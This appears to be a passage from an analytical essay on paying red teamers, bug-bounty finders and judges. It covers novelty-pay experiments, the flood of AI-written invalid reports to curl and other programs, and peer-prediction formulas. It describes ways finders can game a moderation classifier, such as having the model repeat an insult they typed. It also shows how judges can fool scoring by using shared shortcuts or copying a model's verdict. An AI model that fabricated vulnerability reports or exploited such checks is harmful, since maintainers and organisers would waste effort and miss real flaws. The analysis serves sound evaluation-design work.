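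Walter therefore recommends paying for novelty only above a minimum level of harm. This is reasonable, but the experiments didn't test it, because nobody worked under such a rule. Comparing only the replies that reached the minimum also undoes part of the randomisation, because novelty pay affected which replies reached it. The remaining replies may come from more skilled participants in one group than in the other.

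The comparison also uses averages, but an organiser cares about the number of failures found as well. If 30 of 100 control participants and 22 of 100 novelty participants get past the minimum, the novelty group could have the better average and still give the organiser fewer failures to fix.

A similar problem affects Walter's advice that choosing skilled finders matters more than designing incentives. The chapter splits participants at the median performance pay and finds that the upper half produced nearly all of the combined score. Skill probably explains some of this, but so does the method, because performance pay depended on the same harassment scores. A better test would be to rank participants by their first conversation and check whether those ranked higher also score higher in the other two.

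### An efficiency gain built into the formula

Rehse and colleagues reported in their September 2025 draft that novelty pay improved efficiency in April, because the organiser got a higher combined score per unit of bonus money. In July the control group was more efficient. In the finished chapter, they call the April gain an artefact of the payment structure.

The example reply in the table of pay formulas, which has a combined score of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, shows why. The control formula pays 50p for it, or 0.40 points per pound. The April novelty formula pays 20p, or 1.00 point per pound, and the July formula pays 70p, or 0.29. The efficiency ranking would therefore have been the same even if both groups had submitted identical replies. In April, the bonus was the combined score multiplied by a constant, so each pound bought the same number of points however badly the novelty group did.

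Walter treats the July result as confirmation that novelty pay reduces efficiency, but much of that loss is also built into the comparison. If the control group's replies had an average novelty of about 0.35, the novelty group's replies would have needed an average of about 0.55 to match the control group's points per pound. It would be fairer to compare the total value of the findings under equal budgets that include the fixed pay every participant received.

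### Harm scores without a human check

No person checked whether the replies were harassing. The moderation program's score was both the basis for pay and the main measure of success, so false accepts counted as successes and nobody can tell how many there were. A finder could have exploited the program by having the model repeat an insult she had typed herself. Walter's search for phrases such as "repeat after me" found them in fewer than 1% of the April conversations. That suggests simple copying was rare, although finders could have asked for it in other words.

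Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, because the program's errors may differ between the two groups. Novelty pay encourages unusual replies, and a moderation program may be worse at recognising unusual harassment. Some of the fall in harassment scores could therefore be due to the program missing more harassment. It could also have overstated harassment in the novelty group, if people looking for novelty found new kinds of harmless text that it wrongly flagged. Human raters could help settle this by scoring a few hundred replies from each group without knowing which group each reply came from.

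### Other tests of red-team pay

There is little other randomised evidence. Feffer and colleagues list incentives among thirteen ways in which red-teaming instructions differ, but their simulated attackers were AI models, so they didn't test pay. Kaushik and colleagues assigned people at random in the question-writing experiment described earlier, but only the writers who faced a model could earn a bonus, so we can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of having a model to attack.

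Neither Kaushik and colleagues nor Rehse and colleagues tested whether pay makes people fabricate successes. In both experiments, the model's answers came directly from the organisers' software, so participants could not invent transcripts. Testing for fabrication would require randomly assigning participants to flat or per-success pay, letting them submit unsupported claims, and running a trusted check on every claim.

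One non-randomised comparison is more favourable to performance pay. In *Many Episode Learning in a Modular Embodied Agent via End-to-End Interaction* (2022), workers gave commands to an AI agent and received a score out of 10. The researchers lowered the base pay and added a bonus tied to the score, which workers could watch change after each command. Nearly everyone reached the top performance band, up from about two-thirds in the previous round. Each session cost more, but the researchers found more language-understanding errors per dollar. Workers also said the task had become clearer and more enjoyable. Other differences between the two rounds may have contributed to these results, and these workers had only one score to raise.

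## Software bug bounties flooded with invalid reports

In the novelty experiments, the organisers' own software produced and logged every reply, so nobody could make one up. Software bug bounties offer less protection against made-up results, because a finder often looks for security flaws on her own computer and sends in a written report. The first person to report a real flaw earns a bounty that rises with the flaw's severity. Invalid and duplicate reports earn nothing, but the sender usually loses only the time spent writing them. HackerOne (2026), a bounty platform, runs the Internet Bug Bounty, a crowdfunded program for open-source software. Its rules allowed payment only to the first reporter, even when a project credited several. Paying only the first reporter rewards people for finding something new, but it also rewards them for reporting before they have checked, since someone who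 spends two days confirming a flaw may lose the bounty to someone who sent in a guess.

Even a successful bounty receives mostly invalid reports. Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet, gives figures for its bounty in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) and earlier posts. In the five and a half years from April 2019, curl received 477 reports. Of these, 73 (15%) described real vulnerabilities, 92 ordinary bugs and 311 neither. Finders earned $84,260, or about $1,220 per reward. Stenberg called the bounty an "astounding success" and a key part of keeping curl's users safe. He wrote that the many bad reports were usually not a problem because the team could dismiss most of them in a few minutes.

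### Four programs in 2026

The share of curl's reports that described real vulnerabilities fell below 5% in 2025. By July, about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop", text that a language model had written and nobody had properly checked. Most of the invalid reports were therefore not obvious slop, though Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of the people who sent them. Curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive for "made up lies". By then it had paid over $100,000 and confirmed 87 vulnerabilities.

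In HackerOne's data, the number of reports to Ruby, Node and Rails stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose sharply, even though those projects also paid bounties. Stenberg suspects that money was a large part of the problem, but he doesn't know why curl was affected more than the others.

Reports fell after the payments ended. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg wrote in late February that the flood had "dried out substantially". But curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, which may have discouraged some people from reporting. It returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all written with AI. Of these, 15% to 16% were real vulnerabilities, three times the 2025 share, so curl was receiving about six times as many real vulnerabilities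 as in 2025.

Ending the bounty may have driven away people who submitted guesses in the hope of being paid, but AI tools also improved during those months. HackerOne's chief executive also noticed a rise in better AI-assisted reports, according to *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop* (2026), and many programs on its platform still paid. Whatever the cause, curl still received real reports without paying for them.

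The project soon had more vulnerability reports than it could handle, and in July it refused them all. Since 26 October it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where outsiders can help assess them. Stenberg, who explains the new process in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), calls these changes a survival strategy.

HackerOne paused new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty on 27 March. The reason it gave was that AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them, not that reports were fabricated. The fund paid only for flaws that a project's maintainers, often volunteers, had already confirmed, fixed and made public, so an invented flaw had little chance of earning anything. The maintainers' project received 20% of each award. Node.js, which relied on the fund, had to pause its own bounty.

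HackerOne gave no figures for the fund. Across its whole platform, submissions rose 76% in the year to March while the valid share stayed at 25%, so valid reports must also have risen by about 76%. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* (2026), submissions to its competitor Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false or of low quality.

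In July, GitHub (2026) cut its public bounties and created a better-paid tier for researchers with a proven record. It cited a growing queue and wanted fewer "low-effort and AI-generated reports", but it did not publish the number of reports or the share that were valid.

*Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (CSO Online, 2026) reported in March that Google would require stronger proof for some flaws in its open-source software, such as a reproduction in its automated testing system. This evidently wasn't enough, and on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bug bounty. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the company as blaming automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google gave no numbers and promised an update in early 2027. It still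 pays for security improvements to its open-source code, which are harder to fake than a description of a flaw.

### Cheap to write, costly to check

Under the submission condition from the first section, p × B > c, the less time a report takes to write, the lower the chance of success that makes it worth sending. If a finder values her time at $12 an hour and needs ten minutes to have an AI model write a report, the report costs her $2. At curl's average bounty of $1,220, it is worth sending if it has more than a one-in-610 chance of success. If she needed two working days to write a plausible report, it would cost her $192 and need a chance of about one in six.

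Checking reports has not become easier at the same rate. Each report to curl occupied three or four members of its security team for half an hour to three hours each, or at least an hour and a half in total. When 15% of reports are real, the team works for at least 8.5 hours on the others for every vulnerability it confirms, and when 5% are real, it works for more than 28. Some members have only three hours a week for curl.

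AI has also made bad reports harder to spot. Maintainers could once reject many of them because they looked bad, but a language model can write a long, detailed and well-organised report about a flaw that doesn't exist. AI reviewers can be fooled as well. In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) used teams of AI agents to look for flaws and then try to refute them, and discarded about 79% of some 171 candidates before reporting any. In one case, ten AI reviewers unanimously confirmed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, but a single practical test showed that it didn't exist.

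AI tools also find real bugs, so a flood of AI-written reports is not evidence of fabrication. These tools led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl in less than a year. An Anthropic employee using the company's scanner reported one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, with a demonstration that Stenberg called "awesome". Another AI scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which curl's team accepted one after hours of work.

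The valid share also depends on what counts as valid. Stenberg describes a batch of 45 reports in which five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs and one was completely wrong. Only 11% of these reports were valid under a bounty that pays only for vulnerabilities, but 91% were useful to a developer who wants better software.

### Why finders leave the checking to others

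Economists had described the underlying problem before language models made it worse. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, model a finder who spends t hours looking for flaws and v hours checking what she has found. Her profit is

b × Φ × D(t) − W × (t + v)

Here b is the average bounty, D(t) the number of suspected flaws she finds, Φ the share of them that are real, and W the value of an hour of her time. In this model, checking takes time and removes only reports that would have earned nothing, so she does best by setting v to zero and submitting everything. The organiser would prefer her to check, because every report costs it money to process.

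The finder in this model doesn't lie, but doesn't know which suspicions are real and has no reason to check. The model assumes a perfect judge, who never pays for an invalid report, so invalid reports can flood a program even when none of them earns money. A judge who sometimes pays for them makes the problem worse. Laszka and colleagues also assume that checking always gives the right answer and that flaws get harder to find as the search goes on. They leave out duplicate reports, and therefore the race to report first.

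They then compare three remedies. The first is an accuracy threshold, which admits only finders whose share of valid reports is at least α. To meet it, a finder must check this share of her suspected flaws:

(α − Φ) / (α × (1 − Φ))

If 5% of her suspicions are real and the threshold is 15%, she must check 70% of them. Out of 100 suspected flaws, she would then submit the five real ones and about 28 false ones she hadn't checked. With a threshold of 50%, she would have to check 95 of the 100.

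The extra work makes searching less profitable, so strict thresholds reduce the number of valid reports as well as invalid ones. At curl's average bounty, a suspicion with a 5% chance of being real has an expected payout of $61. If each check takes two hours and a finder has to check 70% of her suspicions, the average cost per suspicion is about $17 if she values her time at $12 an hour, and she will probably carry on. At $60 an hour, the cost is $84, and she will quit unless her suspicions are right more often than average.

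The second remedy, a rate limit, caps how many reports a finder can send in a given period. If she has 100 suspected flaws, five of them real, and can send only 20 reports, a random selection will include one real flaw on average. If she first checks about 84 and discards the invalid ones, she can report all five real flaws, because the roughly 16 she hasn't checked also fit under the cap. A rate limit therefore encourages checking without requiring a track record. However, it also prevents an expert who has found 30 real flaws from reporting them all in one period.

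Laszka and colleagues propose a third remedy, which is to reward finders for accuracy instead of excluding inaccurate ones. Unlike a threshold, which holds every finder to the same standard, a reward would lead finders who can check cheaply to check more. If an invalid report costs the organiser $150 to process, checking a suspicion that is 95% likely to be wrong saves the organiser $142.50 on average. If the finder can check it for $24, any reward between those two sums leaves both better off. The organiser would have to base the reward on the reports it receives, because a finder paid for every suspicion she discarded could invent some. The argument rests on theory and numerical analysis, not on a trial with real finders.

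The evidence from practice concerns the first two. HackerOne reported that 54% of submissions were invalid before it introduced accuracy requirements and rate limits, and about 25% afterwards. There was no comparison group, and the company was assessing its own product. In 2026, only 25% of its reports were valid. The 2026 figure may not be comparable with the earlier ones, which may have counted some reports, such as duplicates, as neither valid nor invalid.

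### Newcomers, invited experts and deposits

An accuracy threshold works only if finders have a record to lose. HackerOne lowers a finder's reputation score when a project rejects her report as not applicable. Stenberg found that this mildly deterred experienced users but was pointless for new ones, who could open another account the following week. Most of curl's reports come from people who have never reported anything to the project.

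GitHub now gives finders who have not met HackerOne's accuracy requirement up to four initial submissions. Before the flood of invalid reports, an average of 15% of reports to curl were valid. A newcomer with that rate has a 52% chance that all four of her submissions will be invalid. The limit therefore excludes unlucky beginners as well as bad ones, and a dishonest finder can try to get around it by opening a new account.

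GitHub's invited finders earn much more for the same work:

| Severity | Public bounty | Invitation-only bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A finder qualifies with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Before the change, a critical finding earned anyone $20,000 to more than $30,000, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). The lower public bounties won't do much to stop guessing. If a report costs $2 and has a 1% chance of success, even the $250 bounty makes it worth submitting. Limiting new finders to four reports is probably more effective.

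The two tiers also give a finder a reason to delay reporting a flaw. Someone who has found two critical flaws would earn $20,000 by reporting both at once. If she reports one, waits for her invitation and then reports the other, she earns at least $40,000, but GitHub's users stay exposed to the second flaw while she waits. She also risks losing the second bounty if someone else reports that flaw first.

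Curl's records suggest that a program open only to proven experts would miss many vulnerabilities. Its first 69 bounties went to 27 people, and the top five earned 44 of them. The other 25 went to 22 people, none of whom earned more than two. A program restricted to the top five would have avoided most of the invalid reports but missed more than a third of the rewarded vulnerabilities. It would also have had no way to discover those five, which is why GitHub wants its public program to supply researchers to the private one.

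A deposit does not depend on anyone's record. The finder pays a sum F with each report and gets it back if the report is valid, so she submits only when

p × B > c + (1 − p) × F

Take a guess that costs $2 to write and has a 1% chance of earning $1,220. Without a deposit, it makes an average profit of $10.20. A $20 deposit turns this into a loss of $9.60. A finder who is 90% sure of her report loses only $2 on average from the same deposit. Small deposits can therefore discourage guessing without taking much from careful finders, and opening a new account doesn't help anyone avoid them. (A later section looks at penalties that follow random checks.)

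Stenberg has rejected the idea for now. Collecting and returning small payments from around the world is a lot of work for a volunteer project, and the charge would put off some people with real findings, especially those who are poor, have no convenient way to pay, or have found a single flaw and only want to help. Laszka and colleagues make a similar objection to an older proposal that testers should pay the cost of processing their reports. Unless forfeited deposits go to somebody else, the organiser also gains money each time it rejects a report, which adds to the conflict of interest a vendor already has when it judges reports about its own product.

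### Charging for errors in points

The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, penalised errors with lower scores. Seven finalist teams built AI systems that found and fixed flaws in open-source software without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a review of the competition, that the organisers set the points according to how much of a developer's time a submission would save or waste. An input that demonstrated a flaw, for example by crashing the program, earned up to two points, and a working repair earned up to six.

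The organisers then reduced each team's total on a challenge according to its accuracy there. Teams with 90% accuracy lost almost nothing, those with 50% lost 6% of their points, and those with 40% lost 13%. These figures fit a multiplier of

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of submissions that were correct. If every correct submission is worth the same and a team makes many of them, one more wrong submission costs about 4 × (1 − r)³ × r² times the value of a correct one. The table applies both formulas, including at the two valid shares that curl experienced.

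| Accuracy | Points kept | Cost of one more error, as a share of a correct submission's value |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 94% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 87% | 14% |
| 15% | 48% | 6% |
| 5% | 19% | 0.9% |

The rule is lenient, which suited a competition meant to encourage teams to experiment. An extra error never lowers a team's score by much more than 14% of the value of a correct submission, so a guess with better than about an 11% chance of being right raises the expected score whatever the team's record. The penalty is smallest for the most and the least accurate teams. A team that is wrong 95% of the time has already lost most of its points, so it risks very little with another guess.

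Teams faced a harsher rule when they linked a flaw, its repair and related evidence into a package called a bundle. A fully correct bundle could earn seven points, and an incorrect one could lose up to seven. With seven points at stake either way, a team gains on average only if it is more than 50% sure the bundle is correct. lkmidas (2025), who took part, called the bundle "a risky bonus submission".

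The multiplier would be harder to use in a bounty program. It can only reduce points that a team has already earned, so a finder with no valid reports has nothing to lose, just as a new HackerOne user has no reputation to lose. The competition had seven known finalists, who couldn't register again under another name. Its organizers could also run a program to see whether an input caused a crash, and they tested each team's repairs against the crashing inputs that all the teams had found.

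## Paying judges by comparing their answers: peer prediction

Program crashes gave the AI Cyber Challenge a clear test, but a chatbot's reply often has none as clear, so somebody has to read it and decide whether it is a violation. Paying that judge for each verdict creates the same problem as paying finders for each report. Witkowski and Parkes (2012) give the example of a worker who labels websites for an advertiser and raises his hourly rate by skipping through them carelessly. An expert could catch him, but the organiser needs judges because experts don't have time to check every verdict.

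Peer prediction is a family of payment formulas that work without a trusted check. The organiser gives the same item to several judges and pays each one according to how her answer compares with the others'. Economists and computer scientists developed these formulas for product reviews, surveys and students marking each other's work, and most of the evidence comes from such tasks.

### Why paying for agreement fails

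The simplest formula pays two judges whenever they give the same answer. For example, the ESP Game, which dates from 2004, showed two players the same image and gave them points when they separately typed the same word. It collected labels for more than 100 million images, according to *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (Waggoner and Chen, 2013).

Waggoner and Chen show that such payments bring out only common knowledge, meaning what all the players know and know that the others know. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of more than 25 payment formulas, gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx but does better to type "lynx", because her partner probably can't tell one lynx from another. A judge with a chemistry degree has the same reason to ignore a danger that only a chemist would notice.

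Even equally skilled judges may have to misreport what they think in order to match each other. Suppose that 10% of transcripts contain a violation, and that judges who read carefully are right 80% of the time and make independent errors. A judge will think she has found a violation in 26% of transcripts (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2). When she does, the chance that a second judge agrees is only 38%, so she is more likely to match him by reporting "no violation". Reporting the violation gives her a better chance of matching him only if more than 20% of transcripts contain one.

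Judges can earn even more by not reading the items. Two honest judges agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but two who always answer "no violation" agree every time. This is a dishonest equilibrium of the kind described in the first section, and researchers call it uninformative because the answers don't depend on the items.

Waggoner and Chen prove that no formula can make honesty strictly the best choice unless the organiser knows something about the judges' information or assumes limits on the form it can take. They also prove that almost every formula has equilibria from which the organiser learns nothing. A formula's usefulness in practice depends on whether its assumptions are realistic and how much judges earn in those uninformative equilibria.

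### Scoring the forecast that a verdict implies

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, solved the problem of the judge who expects to be in the minority. They used proper scoring rules, which are formulas for paying forecasters. A rule is strictly proper if a forecaster earns the most on average by stating the probability she really believes. One example, which Liu and Chen (2018) give in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, is

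S(p, y) = 1 − (p − y)²

where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes that rain has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.79 if she says 70%, 0.75 if she says 50% and 0.70 if she says 100%.

Miller and colleagues treat each verdict as a forecast of another judge's verdict. The judge reports only what she thinks of the item. The organiser works out how likely a second judge is to report a violation, given her answer, and scores that probability against what the second judge reports. In the example, "violation" implies a forecast of 38% and "no violation" a forecast of 22%. The scoring rule then gives these payments:

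| Judge's report | Second judge reports "violation" | Second judge reports "no violation" |
|---|---|---|
| "Violation" | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| "No violation" | 0.39 | 0.95 |

A judge who thinks she has found a violation still expects the second judge to disagree. But if the second judge is honest, she now earns an average of 0.76 by reporting it and 0.73 by hiding it. Miller and colleagues prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium under these payments, so anyone who lies while the others are honest earns less on average than they would by being honest.

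The proof assumes that judges make independent errors and care only about their average pay. It also assumes that everyone, including the organiser, knows how common violations are and how often judges err, but a red-teaming organiser is often trying to find these things out. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these figures from past reviews, which is harder when each new model fails in new ways.

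The table also shows that judges can earn more without reading. If they all answer "no violation", each earns 0.95, compared with an average of 0.81 if they are all honest. More generally, honesty is typically not the best-paid equilibrium in the original method, as Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) note in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*.

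Paying for effort this way is expensive too. When everyone else is honest, a judge who reads carefully scores only 0.0074 more per transcript than one who always answers "no violation". If reading takes five minutes and she values her time at $12 an hour, each transcript costs her $1, so the organiser has to multiply the scores by about 136 to make reading worthwhile. Even if the organiser then subtracts a constant so that the lowest payment is zero, each verdict costs about $58 on average. The organiser can subtract more if judges are willing to lose money on some items. Miller and colleagues suggest collecting bonds in advance to cover these losses, like the deposits that curl's founder rejected for bug reports.

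### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the need for the organiser to know the probabilities. Each respondent answers two questions: what she thinks, and what share of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. For a given answer, the score is

ln(actual share / predicted share)

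where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Respondents earn a second score for predicting accurately.

In the transcript example, judges who think they see a violation predict that 38% of the panel will report one, and the others predict 22%. If the transcript really is a violation and the panel is large, 80% will report one, far more than the group's prediction of about 34%, and the answer "violation" scores 0.85. If the transcript is harmless, 20% will report a violation, slightly below the predicted 24%, and the answer "violation" scores −0.19. A judge who thinks she sees a violation puts the chance that it really is one at 31%, so she expects to earn 0.13 by reporting it. She expects to lose 0.31 by answering "no violation", even though she thinks most of the panel will give that answer.

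This protects minority opinions, but it requires a large panel for every item, which would be expensive for thousands of transcripts. Respondents must also start with the same beliefs about how common each answer is, and Lehmann points to published data in which those beliefs differed widely. Other researchers have designed a version that works with three people, but everyone can earn the highest reward by giving the same answer without looking at the item.

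### Subtracting agreement by chance

A judge usually reads many transcripts, and her record shows whether she agrees with others because she reads or because she always gives the same answer. Dasgupta and Ghosh built a payment formula on this idea in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013). For each item, a judge earns

R = A − B, where B = x × y + (1 − x) × (1 − y)

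A is 1 if she and a second judge agree on the item and 0 if they don't. x is the share of items she calls violations, and y is the second judge's share. The organiser calculates both from items that only one of the two judged, so B is how often they would agree by chance. The average reward is the numerator of the kappa formula in the section on Anthropic's crowd red team.

Now suppose that 30% of transcripts contain violations and that careful judges are still right 80% of the time. Two honest judges agree on 68% of transcripts. Each calls 38% of transcripts violations, so their chance agreement is 0.38² + 0.62², or about 53%. They earn 0.68 − 0.53, or about 0.15 per transcript. If both always answer "violation", they agree every time, but their chance agreement is also 100%, so they earn nothing. A judge who tosses a coin also earns nothing on average, whatever the other judge does.

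Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful reading followed by honest reporting is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. A judge can report what she saw, report the opposite, always say yes or always say no, and every other way of reporting is a mixture of these four. The two constant answers add nothing to the expected reward, and mixing honest with reversed answers lowers it. The only other strategy that pays as much as honesty is for everyone to read carefully and then reverse every answer, which is unlikely in practice.

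The proof covers questions with two possible answers. It assumes that careful judges are right more than half the time, that they can't tell hard items from easy ones before reading, and that they don't know whose answers the organiser will compare with theirs. If hard transcripts were longer, for example, judges could read only the short ones.

The reward also shrinks when violations are rare, because honest judges then agree mostly by chance. The last column shows how much the organiser must pay per point to cover $1 of reading time.

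| Share of violations | Actual agreement | Chance agreement | Average reward | Price per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68% | 50% | 0.18 | $6 |
| 30% | 68% | 53% | 0.15 | $7 |
| 10% | 68% | 62% | 0.065 | $15 |
| 1% | 68% | 67% | 0.007 | $140 |

Individual payments vary much more than the averages. When 30% of transcripts contain violations and each point pays $6.61, a judge gains about $3.10 when she agrees with the second judge and loses about $3.50 when she doesn't. On average, these payments only cover her cost of reading. The organiser can add $3.50 to every payment so that nobody loses money, but then a judge who never reads also earns $3.50 per transcript.

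If nobody reads, no single judge gains by starting, so blind answering remains an equilibrium. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that the organiser can eliminate this equilibrium by including a few trusted judges who always read and report honestly, without having to know who they are. This works however few trusted judges there are, but only if the pay is high enough. If 5% of comparisons involve a trusted judge with 80% accuracy, the first crowdworker to start reading gains only 0.0076 points per item. The organiser would have to pay about $132 per point to make that worth $1 of her time, although the incentive grows as others start reading.

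### More than two possible answers

Shnayder, Agarwal, Frongillo and Parkes proposed the correlated agreement mechanism in 2016 for questions with more than two answers. For each pair of answers i and j, the organiser calculates

Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(i) × P(j)

where P(i, j) is how often two judges give those answers to the same item, and P(i) and P(j) are how often each answer occurs overall. A pair counts as agreement if Δ is positive. A judge earns 1 if her answer and a second judge's answer to the same item count as agreement. She loses 1 if her answer to another item and his answer to a third do. With two answers and judges who tend to agree, the average reward is the same as under Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula.

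Suppose that judges call 60% of transcripts harmless, 20% borderline and 20% harmful. If the first judge says "borderline" and the second says "harmful" on 6% of transcripts, that is more than the 4% expected by chance, so the organiser counts this pair as agreement. Judges then get some credit for near misses. But if "borderline" and "harmful" also each count as agreeing with themselves, and neither counts as agreeing with "harmless", the two answers always earn the same amount. A judge then has no financial reason to work out whether a transcript is borderline or harmful, even though that distinction may decide a finder's bounty.

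Lehmann reports that honesty is again the equilibrium that pays judges the most. Judges must answer several similar questions, and the organiser needs enough data to tell which values of Δ are positive.

### What people did under these payments

The best-known test of peer prediction went badly. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues recruited Mechanical Turk workers for an online game about Halloween. Two types of house gave out M&M's and gummy bears in different proportions. In each round, every player in a group of three or four secretly received a sweet from the same house and told a clown which kind it was. The clown couldn't check, so he paid each player by comparing the claims. Players were told they could claim either sweet. Each player received $1 plus her average reward per round, which could be from $0.10 to $1.50.

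The researchers used a generalised version of Miller and colleagues' method. Under one payment rule, honest players average $0.91 a round, while players who all claim the same sweet earn $1.20 or $1.50, depending on which sweet they choose. Players couldn't talk to each other, but they played 20 or 30 rounds and saw a summary of the others' claims after each one. When claiming the same sweet regardless of the truth paid more than honesty, most players ended up doing so.

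Gao and colleagues then tried rules that paid less for identical claims. In one example, players earn $0.15 if they all claim the same sweet and an average of $0.50 if they are all honest. These rules discouraged blind agreement but didn't make the players honest. In a comparison group of 411 people who played alone for a fixed payment, most were consistently honest.

The game made cheating unusually easy. Lehmann points out that players could see the payments and had many rounds to learn to coordinate. Honesty also took no effort, since players already knew which sweet they had received. Judging a long transcript does take effort, and people on flat pay might put in less of it. The experiment therefore shows that peer prediction can lead people to lie when they would otherwise tell the truth, but not how it compares with flat pay when finding out the truth is hard work.

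Results for Prelec's truth serum look better, but most of the tests didn't really test the formula, because researchers usually just told participants that honest answers would maximise their pay, without explaining why. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and finds that it improves accuracy slightly but reliably. In experiments by Weaver and Prelec, people said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Some earned money for each name they claimed to recognise, much as a red teamer earns money for each claimed success, and they claimed more of the invented names. Telling them that honest answers would earn the most removed nearly all of this effect.

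Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) had laypeople assess the quality of online content under several incentive schemes. Lehmann reports that people in the truth-serum group were more accurate than those paid by a proper scoring rule. But according to Gao and colleagues, the difference was that the truth-serum group read a description of the truth serum. The description may have improved their work regardless of what the formula paid. An organiser could cheaply try giving judges such a description, but judges who work for months may notice that honesty doesn't always pay best and stop believing the description.

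In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, participants received no such promise and saw only their scores after each answer. They claimed fewer invented names as the survey went on, which Lehmann considers weak evidence that the formula itself works. Lehmann concludes that evidence for the whole family of formulas is sparse and generally weak, and doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business.

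### A bet that people can understand

Complexity is one reason for the shortage of good tests, since few participants can follow a logarithmic score. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, tested a formula simple enough to show on the screen. Anyone who answers yes to a question earns

stake × (share who answer yes − expected share)

and anyone who answers no earns the opposite. If the expected share is 44%, the stake is £1 and 60% of people answer yes, each of them gains 16p and everyone who answered no loses 16p. A person whose own experience suggests yes has reason to think that yes is more common than expected, so an honest answer is a good bet. This requires everyone to start from the same expected share, which the organiser can take from an earlier survey.

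In the first experiment, 210 American students guessed which of two boxes of coloured balls was the real one. Before each guess, they could count the zeros in a grid to see a ball from the real box. Students on peer betting did the counting 14 to 16 percentage points more often than those on flat pay. Paying for correct guesses, which needs a trusted check, raised the rate by 23 points over flat pay. At similar stakes, peer betting produced about two-thirds as much extra effort as a trusted check.

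In the second experiment, 642 UK students reported whether they had been in situations that broke Covid-19 guidance, such as sharing a lift. When the question was whether this had happened at least once in the past week, peer betting raised the share of yes answers by 8 to 10 percentage points. Showing people the previous week's results without a bet had no clear effect. There was no similar rise when the question was about at least two occasions. The true answers were unknown, so some of the additional admissions may have been false.

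These results are more encouraging than Gao and colleagues', but the participants had little opportunity to coordinate. Baillon and colleagues cancel all bets if everyone gives the same answer, so judges who all agree blindly earn nothing, but a single dissenter is enough to restore the payments. In the example with 30% violations, the expected share of "violation" verdicts is 38%, and honest judges earn on average 0.15 times the stake. If nine in ten judges coordinate on "violation", each of them earns 0.52 times the stake.

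Comparing answers with those of trusted peers avoids this weakness. Lehmann describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues with 1,284 people. Some of them earned more the closer their predictions came to those of a separate team of proven forecasters. These participants were more accurate than those on flat pay and almost as accurate as those paid according to what happened. The proven forecasters earned money for accuracy, so participants couldn't profit by agreeing among themselves on an easy answer.

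### Shortcuts that judges share

Gao and colleagues tested an early method of peer prediction. With formulas that compare answers across many items, honest reporting is the best-paid equilibrium, so blind agreement no longer pays more. But people don't necessarily find the best-paid equilibrium. The Halloween players didn't become honest even when honesty paid much better than identical claims.

With enough judges and items, Liu and Chen's method makes honesty a judge's best choice even if others are dishonest, as long as each judge treats all her items the same way. But like Dasgupta and Ghosh, they assume that the true answer is the only reason judges' observations are correlated.

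Real transcripts offer many other things to go on, such as the length of a reply, an apology in its first line or an alarming word. Suppose that 38% of transcripts contain a certain word and that two judges call exactly those transcripts violations. They always agree, and their chance agreement is 53%, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula pays them 0.47 per item. Honest judges earn 0.15 and have to read the transcripts. The word doesn't even need to have anything to do with harm. (The next section covers a proof that cheap shared signals of this kind defeat peer prediction.)

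A shortcut can also tempt a judge whose colleagues are all honest. If the word gives the right answer 70% of the time and its errors are unrelated to her colleagues' errors, she earns 0.10 points per item by searching for it. Reading the item earns her only 0.05 points more, so the organiser has to pay about $20 per point, instead of $6.61, to make $1 of reading time worthwhile.

Pasting each transcript into a language model is a better shortcut, because the model's answer is usually informative and other judges can get the same one. If a model is right 90% of the time and gives everyone the same verdict, two judges who copy it earn 0.45 per item, and even a lone copier among honest judges earns 0.20, more than the 0.15 she would earn by reading. Her verdicts would also be more accurate than the honest judges', but the organiser could have run the model itself for much less. If most judges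 copy the same model, a finder who discovers a kind of transcript it misjudges can get past the panel.

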